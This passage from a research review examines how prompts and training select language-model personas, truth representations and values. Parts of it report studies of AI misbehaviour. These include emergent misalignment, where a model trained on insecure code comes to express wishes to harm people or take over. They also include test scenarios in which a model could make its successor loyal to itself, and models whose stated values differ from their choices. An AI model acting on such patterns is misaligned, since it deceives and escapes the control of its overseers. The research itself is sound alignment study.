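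Fine-tuning allowed a clearer comparison. The researchers rescaled the probe's output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, then checked whether it defended the claim when challenged and whether it reasoned from it when answering a later question.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
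|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice (emergent misalignment) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful material makes it malicious more generally. Its shift of 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. With equal amounts of training, emergent misalignment still shifted Llama's probe scores further than character training did.

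The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 0.12 figure comes from an earlier layer and measures how far the character's beliefs rose relative to rejected falsehoods. At the other two rows' layer, that measure was 0.20 for Open Character Training and close to zero for the 300 answers. The misaligned models also defended harmless false claims about geography, so their high rates partly reflect a general tendency to defend false claims. The contrast is still large. A model trained on 300 answers to speak as Darwin usually drops Darwin's errors when someone objects, often while staying in character.

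### When the representation of truth does move

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes without training the model. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and trained a probe to predict from the hidden state at the answer whether the answer was factually correct. When a user announced that it was opposite day, the probe's readings reversed. The probe had probably learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

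The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples to track truth under both conditions. Then they replayed two role-playing conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model talks about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe placed basic science facts roughly where it had before. But it reversed the answers to questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", placing the false answer on the true side. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it plainly as fiction.

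Three differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Whether "you" experience anything depends on who is speaking, but whether the aether exists does not depend on whether the model is playing Darwin. A conversation of many turns also provides more evidence about the speaker than one system prompt. Finally, Sturgeon and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's own answer. This difference probably matters least, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn.

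### Selecting a speaker

The experiments support a version of the selection view in which a role prompt changes which speaker the model represents more than it changes what the model represents as true. This makes sense because a text predictor continuing a letter by Darwin needs to represent what Darwin would say, but doesn't need to lose its information about later discoveries. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe could separate the character's beliefs from falsehoods the character rejects with 95% accuracy, using a direction almost exactly at right angles to the one that represents truth. The probe may simply detect what an outdated theory sounds like, so this result does not yet prove that the network keeps a record of Darwin's beliefs.

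The evidence fits less well with the simplest Bayesian account, in which the prompt shifts probability from the Assistant to Darwin and the Assistant fades. In Gemma 3 4B, many of the Assistant's features stayed active in every role. This looks more like the prompt selecting an Assistant who plays Darwin, which would also explain why the model gives up Darwin's beliefs so easily. The truth and feature experiments tested only post-trained models. A base model, which has no trained Assistant, might adopt Darwin's beliefs more fully, or it might separate what is true from what the character believes just as well.

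### What linear methods can miss

Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction with the same meaning everywhere. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this for the Assistant in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by rebuilding the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two separate English runs produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and it was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89, so noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts, so translation errors could explain some of it.

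A threshold set in English would also be too high for all 30 other languages, where the default Assistant already fell below it, so capping would have altered ordinary answers. The choice of axis mattered less in practice than the geometry suggests. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, using each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis.

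Averaging over situations also hides differences. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that respond to personality prompts across 30 topics. On a two-dimensional map, the most distant topics within one personality trait were about as far apart as different traits. A method that ignores the topic reached a personality score of 9.43 out of 10, and choosing neurons to suit the situation raised it only to 9.59, so the fixed set was nearly as effective on this test.

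A linear probe for truth can also miss a change in how the model produces its answers. Suppose the network represents "true" and "what this speaker believes" separately, and a later layer selects which one determines the answer. A role prompt could switch the selection from the first to the second without moving any statement along the truth direction, so the probe would correctly show no change. To detect the switch, researchers would have to alter the activations along the truth direction during role-play and check whether Darwin's answers change too.

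## Was the behaviour there before post-training?

Most of the models in the experiments on ethical and role prompts had already been through post-training. When such a model responds to "please avoid stereotypes", the behaviour could come from pretraining, post-training or both. The selection view credits pretraining, but "already present" can mean three different things:

1. The base model gives the behaviour a probability above zero.
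2. A short prompt in ordinary language reliably brings out the behaviour in the base model as a coherent pattern.
3. Post-training adds nothing to the behaviour.

The first claim is true of almost any text, so it is uninformative. A network computes its probabilities with an exponential function, which never reaches zero. If every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of one in a thousand, the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and will never appear in practice. The third claim is too strong even for Marks and colleagues, who think post-training can teach new abilities. The selection view depends on the second claim, which experiments can test. The prompt has to be short and natural because a long or specially optimised one could itself supply the behaviour.

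### Turning a base model into an assistant

The fourteen-conversation prompt of 2021 already turned a base model into a rough assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked how much post-training adds to that. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model also ranked that token first 77.7% of the time, and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot".

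These figures make the two models look more alike than they are. Much of any text is easy to predict from the words before it, so two models with quite different habits would still agree at most positions. The few tokens that differ can also determine the text that follows. If the chat model has already written "I cannot", the base model will probably continue with a refusal, even if it would never have started one.

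The researchers then tested the second claim more directly with URIAL, a 671-word prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample answers. OpenAI models scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety, which they judged from replies to 200 harmful requests.

| Base model | Plain template: average (safety) | URIAL: average (safety) | Post-trained version: average (safety) |
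|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |

In one variant, the prompt contained only one sample answer, about renewable energy, and Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 for safety. That answer doesn't show how to handle a harmful request, so most of the gain probably came from the ethical instructions in the description, which ask for harmlessness and allow the assistant to refuse. The base models that failed to respond to ethical instructions in the study by Liu, Xue and colleagues were far smaller.

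Later comparisons were less favourable to URIAL. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on more models with MT-Bench, a test in which every question has a follow-up and a judge scores both answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: post-trained |
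|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the first-answer score with URIAL barely changed, while the post-trained score rose by 1.6 points. Post-training seems to have added more as developers got better at it. Some of the shortfall on second answers came from the prompt, whose examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding follow-ups to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the post-trained version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

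Zhao and colleagues also found that base models need less prompting than is commonly thought. When the software always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Base models may often look incapable because random sampling picks an unlikely token and the text then strays off topic. Post-trained models scored about the same under all these settings.

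The content of the examples mattered too. Moving each answer in a set of six examples to the wrong question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification, but examples of open-ended answers evidently do more than show the format.

Together, these results support the second claim for an assistant's manner and much of its caution, and count against the third. The models are from 2023 and 2024. Newer base models should play the assistant role more easily because the web now contains many conversations with AI assistants, but for the same reason they would be weaker evidence of what a model can learn from human writing alone.

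### Moral judgement that a short prompt misses

A base model can also contain information that a simple prompt doesn't bring out. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked four base models to label moral claims true or false, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. The 2,024 claims came from Norm Bank, a collection of ordinary people's moral judgements. With a carefully designed prompt and no examples, Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than guessing, and the 70B version got about 75% right. The chat versions of these two models scored about 8 percentage points higher.

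The researchers then used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It starts with a few random labels and keeps adding and changing them to raise

Σᵢ log p(labelᵢ | claimᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

while removing contradictions. No person provides any of the labels. The search accepts most changes that raise the total, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. The labels it found were right at least 81% of the time for every model, which was better than the chat versions managed even with many examples in the prompt.

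The hidden ability was uneven on a second benchmark, ETHICS. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant.

This puts moral judgement between the first two claims. The base models' ability went well beyond a probability above zero, but a short prompt didn't reliably bring it out. The method has the model judge each example alongside many others it has already labelled, so it resembles a very long prompt whose labels come from the model. It probably also helps that both datasets have been public for years, since the models' training data may include some of the answers. And a model that can label an action as wrong won't necessarily avoid it, as the studies of moral self-correction showed.

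### Features before and after post-training

Marks and colleagues review evidence that post-training mostly reuses the base model's internal features instead of creating new ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on a base model's hidden states usually works well on the post-trained version too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. Templeton and colleagues found that amplifying features that respond to sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people in pretraining text made the Assistant behave the same way. Other features active in ordinary chats also respond to older chatbots such as Alexa.

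This shows that the parts existed before post-training, but not that the base model would combine them in the same way. The evidence may also be lopsided. As Marks and colleagues point out, features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, in which case researchers would tend to miss the new ones. The second claim requires features to carry over, but their carry-over doesn't establish that claim and provides little evidence about the third.

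### Changing what a model reads about AI

A stronger test is to change the pretraining text and see whether the same prompt produces different behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news stories and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

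The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, but not the other 1,503. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
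|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The role prompt was the same for all four models, so the differences come from their training documents. In Bayesian terms, the invented documents changed the probability of each kind of speaker given the label "an AI assistant". The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence for an effect of the bad examples is much weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may only mean that the model's answers moved closer to chance. There was also no rise on questions the documents didn't cover.

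Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between replies. Post-training did not erase the difference between the models. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had read about good AI. But the model that had read about bad AI behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training.

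When the good documents appeared also mattered. Adding them only in the last 1% of training, with a tenth as much invented text, worked nearly as well after post-training as adding them throughout (15.2% bad choices against 13.2%). If a model simply learned how common each kind of AI is in its training text, their timing shouldn't matter.

The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can supply the pattern a role prompt brings out, but it used small models, multiple-choice questions and one training run per condition. It also left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* extends the idea by adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents, so that the model learns the desired character itself and not just stories about well-behaved AI.

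### Narrow training, broad changes

Small amounts of further training provide some of the most surprising evidence. Marks and colleagues describe the original case of emergent misalignment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The training examples contained only code, so the model must have learned the connection between insecure code and malice elsewhere.

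Wang and colleagues looked for this connection inside GPT-4o and found a feature that became more active after such training. Adjusting the feature could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the training seems to have reactivated a kind of character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

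Inoculation prompting is a way to prevent this. Researchers train on the same insecure code but change the user's request so that it explicitly asks for insecure code, and the model does not become malicious in other conversations. Bayes' theorem suggests why:

odds of malice after = odds of malice before × p(insecure code | malicious, request) / p(insecure code | helpful, request)

In the earlier example, where 1% of speakers were malicious, insecure code raised the probability that the speaker was malicious to about 5%. When the user asks for insecure code, helpful and malicious programmers are about equally likely to write it, so the probability stays near 1%.

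A habit of writing bad code doesn't easily explain this result on its own, since the model trains on the same code in both cases. However, the model might have learned to be malicious only after a request of that kind. Testing it on unrelated questions, each preceded by a similar request, would help distinguish these explanations.

Tice and colleagues report that alignment pretraining, which includes text about good AI, did not stop their models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training. That makes sense if the malicious characters in the training text are mostly human, because adding stories about good AI doesn't remove them.

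These experiments change the weights, so they show what a little training can bring out, and only indirectly what a prompt can. The link to prompting comes from Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, which are directions in hidden-state space. Marks and colleagues note that the same directions respond whether a trait changes through a system prompt, examples or training.

### What a prompt cannot add

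If prompts mainly select behaviours the model already has, they should be bad at teaching it new ones. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It studies prefix-tuning, which places optimised vectors before the input at every layer. A text prompt also becomes a set of vectors at every layer, so it is a special case of a prefix and cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

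At each position i, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can read. Adding a prefix of one vector, s, gives attention one more place to look. If the prefix takes a share A′ᵢ₀, the weight on every other token j shrinks by the same factor:

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − A′ᵢ₀)

For example, if three words had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half the attention, their new weights are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the attention layer becomes

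t′ᵢ = A′ᵢ₀ W_V s + (1 − A′ᵢ₀) tᵢ

where tᵢ is the output without the prefix and W_V is the matrix that determines what attention copies from a token. The prefix scales down the old output and adds a push in the fixed direction W_V s. The text being processed affects only how strong the push is. Training the weights, by contrast, can change which words the layer attends to.

The formula describes a single attention layer when its other inputs stay the same. This condition is guaranteed only at the first layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, so it can alter attention in later layers, though in more limited ways than training can. To test whether the limit still matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then optimised prefixes for other tasks.

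| Tasks in pretraining | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards | Sort downwards | 0% |
| Sort upwards, sort downwards, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four, in a deeper network | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four, in a deeper network | Count how often each digit occurs | 1% |

Training all the weights of the first network to sort in descending order gave 85%, so the network could learn the task. The failures resemble the result in GINC, where prompts built on unseen concepts did not work. But the third row shows that a prefix can combine skills into a behaviour that pretraining never included. A model asked to "explain this diagnosis kindly and without stereotypes" may have learned each part separately and never seen them together.

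*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, yet they still performed badly. An inability to change attention may therefore not be the main problem. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a change in attention. A prefix that takes half the attention changes the overall pattern a great deal, even if the other words split the rest in the same proportions as before.

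The formula also allows more learning than it first appears to, because with several prefix vectors the push is a weighted sum, and the weights can depend on the text being processed. Petrov and colleagues found that the weights hardly varied with the text for their optimised prefixes. But they can vary when the prompt is a list of solved examples, because a model that attends to the examples most like the current question gets a different push for each question. This is the weighted vote that Han and colleagues described, and it may be how models manage tasks such as the flipped labels.

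*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' theorem to study the limits of prompting. If a model predicts as a perfect Bayesian would, then for any single task that had a nonzero probability in pretraining, some long enough prompt can make the model nearly optimal. There is no such guarantee for a task unlike any in pretraining, or for a mixture of tasks.

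They demonstrated this with small networks trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. Suppose the goal is to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After six flips with one head, the Bayesian estimate is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, which is still uncertain. A longer list of flips would remove most of that uncertainty. But no list works well for a target that is equally likely to be a 20% coin or an 80% coin, because more flips concentrate the model's probability on a single bias. Changing the weights solved this task too.

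Six optimised vectors did much better than any six flips on the single coin. Such vectors even made untrained transformers good predictors. So an input that produces a behaviour doesn't prove that training put the behaviour there, which is why the second claim has to specify ordinary language.

The number of possible prompts also limits what a short prompt can do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts but about 10⁶⁰ ways to answer 200 yes-or-no questions, so most sets of answers have no ten-token prompt that produces them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more general results of this kind in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, including that a prompt much shorter than the task usually cannot make a model succeed if it fails without the prompt. This partly supports the selection view, because when a short instruction improves answers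 to thousands of bias questions, most of the information in those answers must come from the weights and the questions. However, this argument doesn't show which stage of training put that information in the weights.

Yu and colleagues also prove that when a prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Commercial assistants don't do this even with system prompts of thousands of tokens, so the result must apply to more extreme cases than everyday use.

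### What post-training adds

Following instructions is partly a trained skill, since a base model often continues a request instead of carrying it out. After post-training, a short request is enough where a base model may need a page of examples, though the resulting behaviour might be the same. The training curves from Ganguli and colleagues also fit this account, since ethical instructions had a stronger effect as RLHF progressed.

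Post-training can also override what a model learned earlier. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a base model trains on more documents. They invented a job in which the model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another version on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

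The researchers then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. So the earlier reading determined which motive each model took from the ambiguous examples, as the selection view would predict. But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

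Baines and colleagues were surprised that just 164 examples could undo so much midtraining. This is less surprising from a Bayesian point of view. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so they are not evidence for either. If each of the 164 favoured profit by only two to one, together they would multiply the odds of the profit motive by about 10⁴⁹. The result is a reason to doubt that midtraining alone can make a model safe, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that training selects among motives.

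Two other results are harder to reconcile with selection. In one experiment, the later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. If that training had selected a "charter-following dispatcher" as a whole, the model should have followed all seven. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never exposed to the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

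The other result concerns reinforcement learning. After ordinary training on ambiguous examples, a Gemma 4 model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reduced this gap to 8 points, and both models came to prefer profit. The rewards fitted both motives equally well, so if they had acted only as evidence about the model's character, the gap should not have changed. Perhaps reinforcement learning favoured profit because picking the cheapest ship is easier than checking a list of rules. A version that went through reinforcement learning with written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

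After training with the 164 conflicting examples, the GLM model still generated text discussing and endorsing the charter about as often as before, so asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. Post-training can therefore remove a base model's pattern from its decisions while leaving it in the model's descriptions of itself.

These experiments used a fictional job and fairly light post-training, and the version with written reasoning had only 256 steps of reinforcement learning. Developers train their leading models for far longer and reward them for solving problems, not for resembling any text. Such training could produce ways of working that no writer in the pretraining text showed, and a prompt to the finished assistant might then select among those too. Researchers could test this by saving copies of one model before, during and after a long run of reinforcement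 learning, giving each copy the same ethical instruction, and checking whether any short prompt gets the earliest copy to behave like the last.

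## When the training data is inconsistent in its values

If a prompt selects among patterns in the training text, its effect depends on how consistent those patterns are. People who write on the web disagree about right and wrong, combine views in unexpected ways, and often fail to do what they recommend. Each of these problems affects a framing differently.

Framings work because sources in the training data differ in their values. If one forum mocks a religious minority and another defends it, a prompt that sounds like the second forum will probably get a more respectful continuation.

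A framing is less useful when writers' values on one topic don't predict their values on another. A scrupulously honest writer may have little patience with other people's feelings. If honest writers are no kinder than anyone else, a framing that gets the model to write like them won't make its output kinder.

Sources can also act against the values they state. A company may praise openness in its code of conduct but hide bad news in its press releases. A prompt framed in moral language might then steer the model toward text that talks about morality, with little effect on the model's conduct.

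### Honesty and kindness, with invented numbers

Suppose that half the sources in the training text are honest and half are kind, and that a framing raises the probability of an honest source from 0.5 to 0.9. If the framing is evidence about kindness only through honesty, then

p(kind) = 0.9 × p(kind | honest) + 0.1 × p(kind | not honest)

| Relationship between the values | Share of honest sources that are kind | Share of other sources that are kind | Probability of a kind source after the framing |
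|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| They often go together | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| They are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They tend to conflict | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.34 |

The change in kindness equals the change in honesty, 0.4, times the gap between the two shares. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is also 0.4, so kindness rises by only 0.16. If the values tend to conflict, as they might on a web where many people are proud of their "brutal honesty", asking for honesty makes the model less kind.

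The same arithmetic applies when sources praise a value without always practising it. Suppose a framing raises the probability that the source praises honesty from 0.5 to 0.9, and that 60% of sources that praise honesty practise it, compared with 50% of the others. The framing makes praise of honesty much more likely, but it raises the probability that the source is honest only from 0.55 to 0.59.

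A user can of course ask for honesty and kindness together. The difficulty is with all the values that the prompt doesn't mention.

### A truthful persona

Researchers have studied this most closely for truth. In Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, the question is how a model could tell truth from falsehood when its training text contains both and labels neither. No source is right about everything. The researchers' hypothesis is that sources that are usually right also share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model can group them. The BBC and the New York Times would belong to one group, and the conspiracy site InfoWars to another. In their notation, a persona λ generates agents θ, and each agent generates text x:

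θ ~ p(θ | λ), x ~ p(x | θ)

A model that infers a source's persona from a few sentences can estimate whether that source will be right about a subject the model has never seen it discuss.

Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the question, before Alpaca had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.) Probes on the fixed instruction before the question did no better than chance. Probes on the finished answer did only slightly better than those on the question, so most of the detectable information was already present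 at the question. Joshi and colleagues think this information probably reflects the question's style or a false assumption in it. The probe worked better on economics than on stereotypes, and for one of the six largest topics it did not beat chance.

Next they trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on 164 others that involved different facts. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

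| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Ordinary search questions (MS MARCO) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training the model to answer ordinary questions did not make it more truthful, so the gain came from something specific to the truthful answers. Training on truthful answers to 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, with no training, also raised truthfulness substantially, although 10 examples did not. We would expect these results if the examples select a persona that the model already has.

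However, the correct answer in TruthfulQA is often "no", so a model could improve just by learning to contradict the question. The separate set of misconceptions was meant to check for such shortcuts, and the gain on it was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. The fall from 54% to 31% after untruthful training was much clearer. Alpaca had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone produced the persona.

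### Arithmetic worlds

To control the training text completely, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on synthetic arithmetic equations. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful agent writes that 3 op 2 equals 5, and an untruthful agent writes 1. Each equation begins with a token that names the agent.

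One experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. G's equations in that data were nearly always correct. The experiment then tested how the model would complete equations in which D, E, F and G used the fourth operator.

In a world with a shared truthful persona, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The model answered truthfully as G on the new operator and untruthfully as D, the least truthful agent. In the other world, A, B and C were each truthful about two operators, with little overlap. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but the model answered untruthfully as G because the agent whose record most resembled G's used the false meaning of the new operator.

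The model gave the wrong answer even though it had the right one available and the speaker had an excellent record. It lacked a pattern connecting truthfulness about one operator to truthfulness about another. The equivalent in language would be a prompt that establishes a speaker as fair about race and sex, followed by a continuation that is unfair about disability because others in the training text wrote that way.

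Probes at the equals sign also tested whether the model computes one answer or both. In the world with a shared persona, they recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, whichever agent was speaking. For control answers from an unrelated operation, the figures were about 46% and 25%. The model apparently computes both answers and then selects the one that suits the agent.

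Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds are simpler than the web in ways that matter. In these worlds, a token identifies each agent, while a reader of web text has to infer the author. True and false answers are equally easy to compute. Truthful agents also agree about nearly everything, unlike real ones.

### How far this carries over to values

How strongly truth clusters is uncertain even in ordinary text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, measured this in news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Of the mentions marked as certain, 2.1% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. So if one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from 2.1%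 to about 4.3%.

The association is real but small, and the measure is indirect. Labels of this kind usually record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place may be labelled "false". The figures may partly reflect articles about things that didn't happen.

The same paper calculates how much a model gains by keeping track of truth. If a share ρ of texts contain only true statements and the rest contain random ones, knowing which kind of text this is saves

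H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the next fact. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In the toy transformers, training first produced memory of individual facts, and only later a direction in hidden-state space that separated true contexts from false ones.

In the invented example, when 70% of honest sources and 30% of the others are kind, knowing whether a source is honest removes about 0.12 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is kind. If honesty and kindness always occurred together, it would remove the whole bit. Training therefore gives a model much less reason to connect values that are only loosely related.

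Truth also has an advantage over values because true statements describe the same world and so have to be consistent with each other. Sources that are right about different subjects therefore agree wherever those subjects overlap. Nothing comparable makes people who care about honesty care about kindness. Joshi and colleagues were also able to define truth as what most experts in a field accept. That definition works for vaccines, and perhaps for some moral judgements, such as that torturing animals for fun is wrong, but there is no such agreement on euthanasia. The account of truthful personas might apply well to norms that nearly everyone shares and badly to contested ones, and it needs testing for each pair of values.

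### Which values go together

Psychologists have measured which values tend to go together in people. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges 19 values in a circle. People who hold one value tend to hold the neighbouring values too, such as independence of thought and a taste for novelty. Both of these conflict with conformity, which is on the opposite side of the circle.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, a 57-item questionnaire based on this theory and compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. With the standard instructions, the correlations between a model's answers did not resemble the human ones. When the researchers added "Answer as a person that is", followed by a value such as "obeying all rules and laws", the correlations closely matched the human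 ones. Stating one value raised the scores of neighbouring values and lowered the scores of those across the circle.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports the same circular pattern in models prompted with values. The models matched human data better when the simulated population had a realistic mix of values, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

These findings favour the selection view, because the prompt mentioned one value and the model supplied the others. They also show that side effects are normal, so a developer who asks for strict obedience to rules should expect less emphasis on independence, as in the last row of the table on honesty and kindness. But the models answered all 57 items in one session, so they could have kept later answers consistent with earlier ones. Their training data may also have included descriptions of Schwartz's circle,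 a standard topic in psychology.

In another test, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found almost no effect from adding the bare name of a value, such as "universalism", to items from a shorter Schwartz questionnaire. A value unrelated to the item usually changed the answer more than the relevant one did. The results might differ because of the wording. "Answer as a person that is protecting the natural environment" describes a speaker, while almost anyone could have written a question ending in "universalism", though its source is probably a textbook.

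### People with unusual combinations of views

Even when two values usually go together, many people hold one without the other. According to a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested whether models can write as these people would.

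Each prompt described a person by a group and an opinion, for example a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The model wrote statements that this person would make, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion. The table gives the share that did, averaged over seven models from 2023.

| Subject | Opinion only | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
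|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

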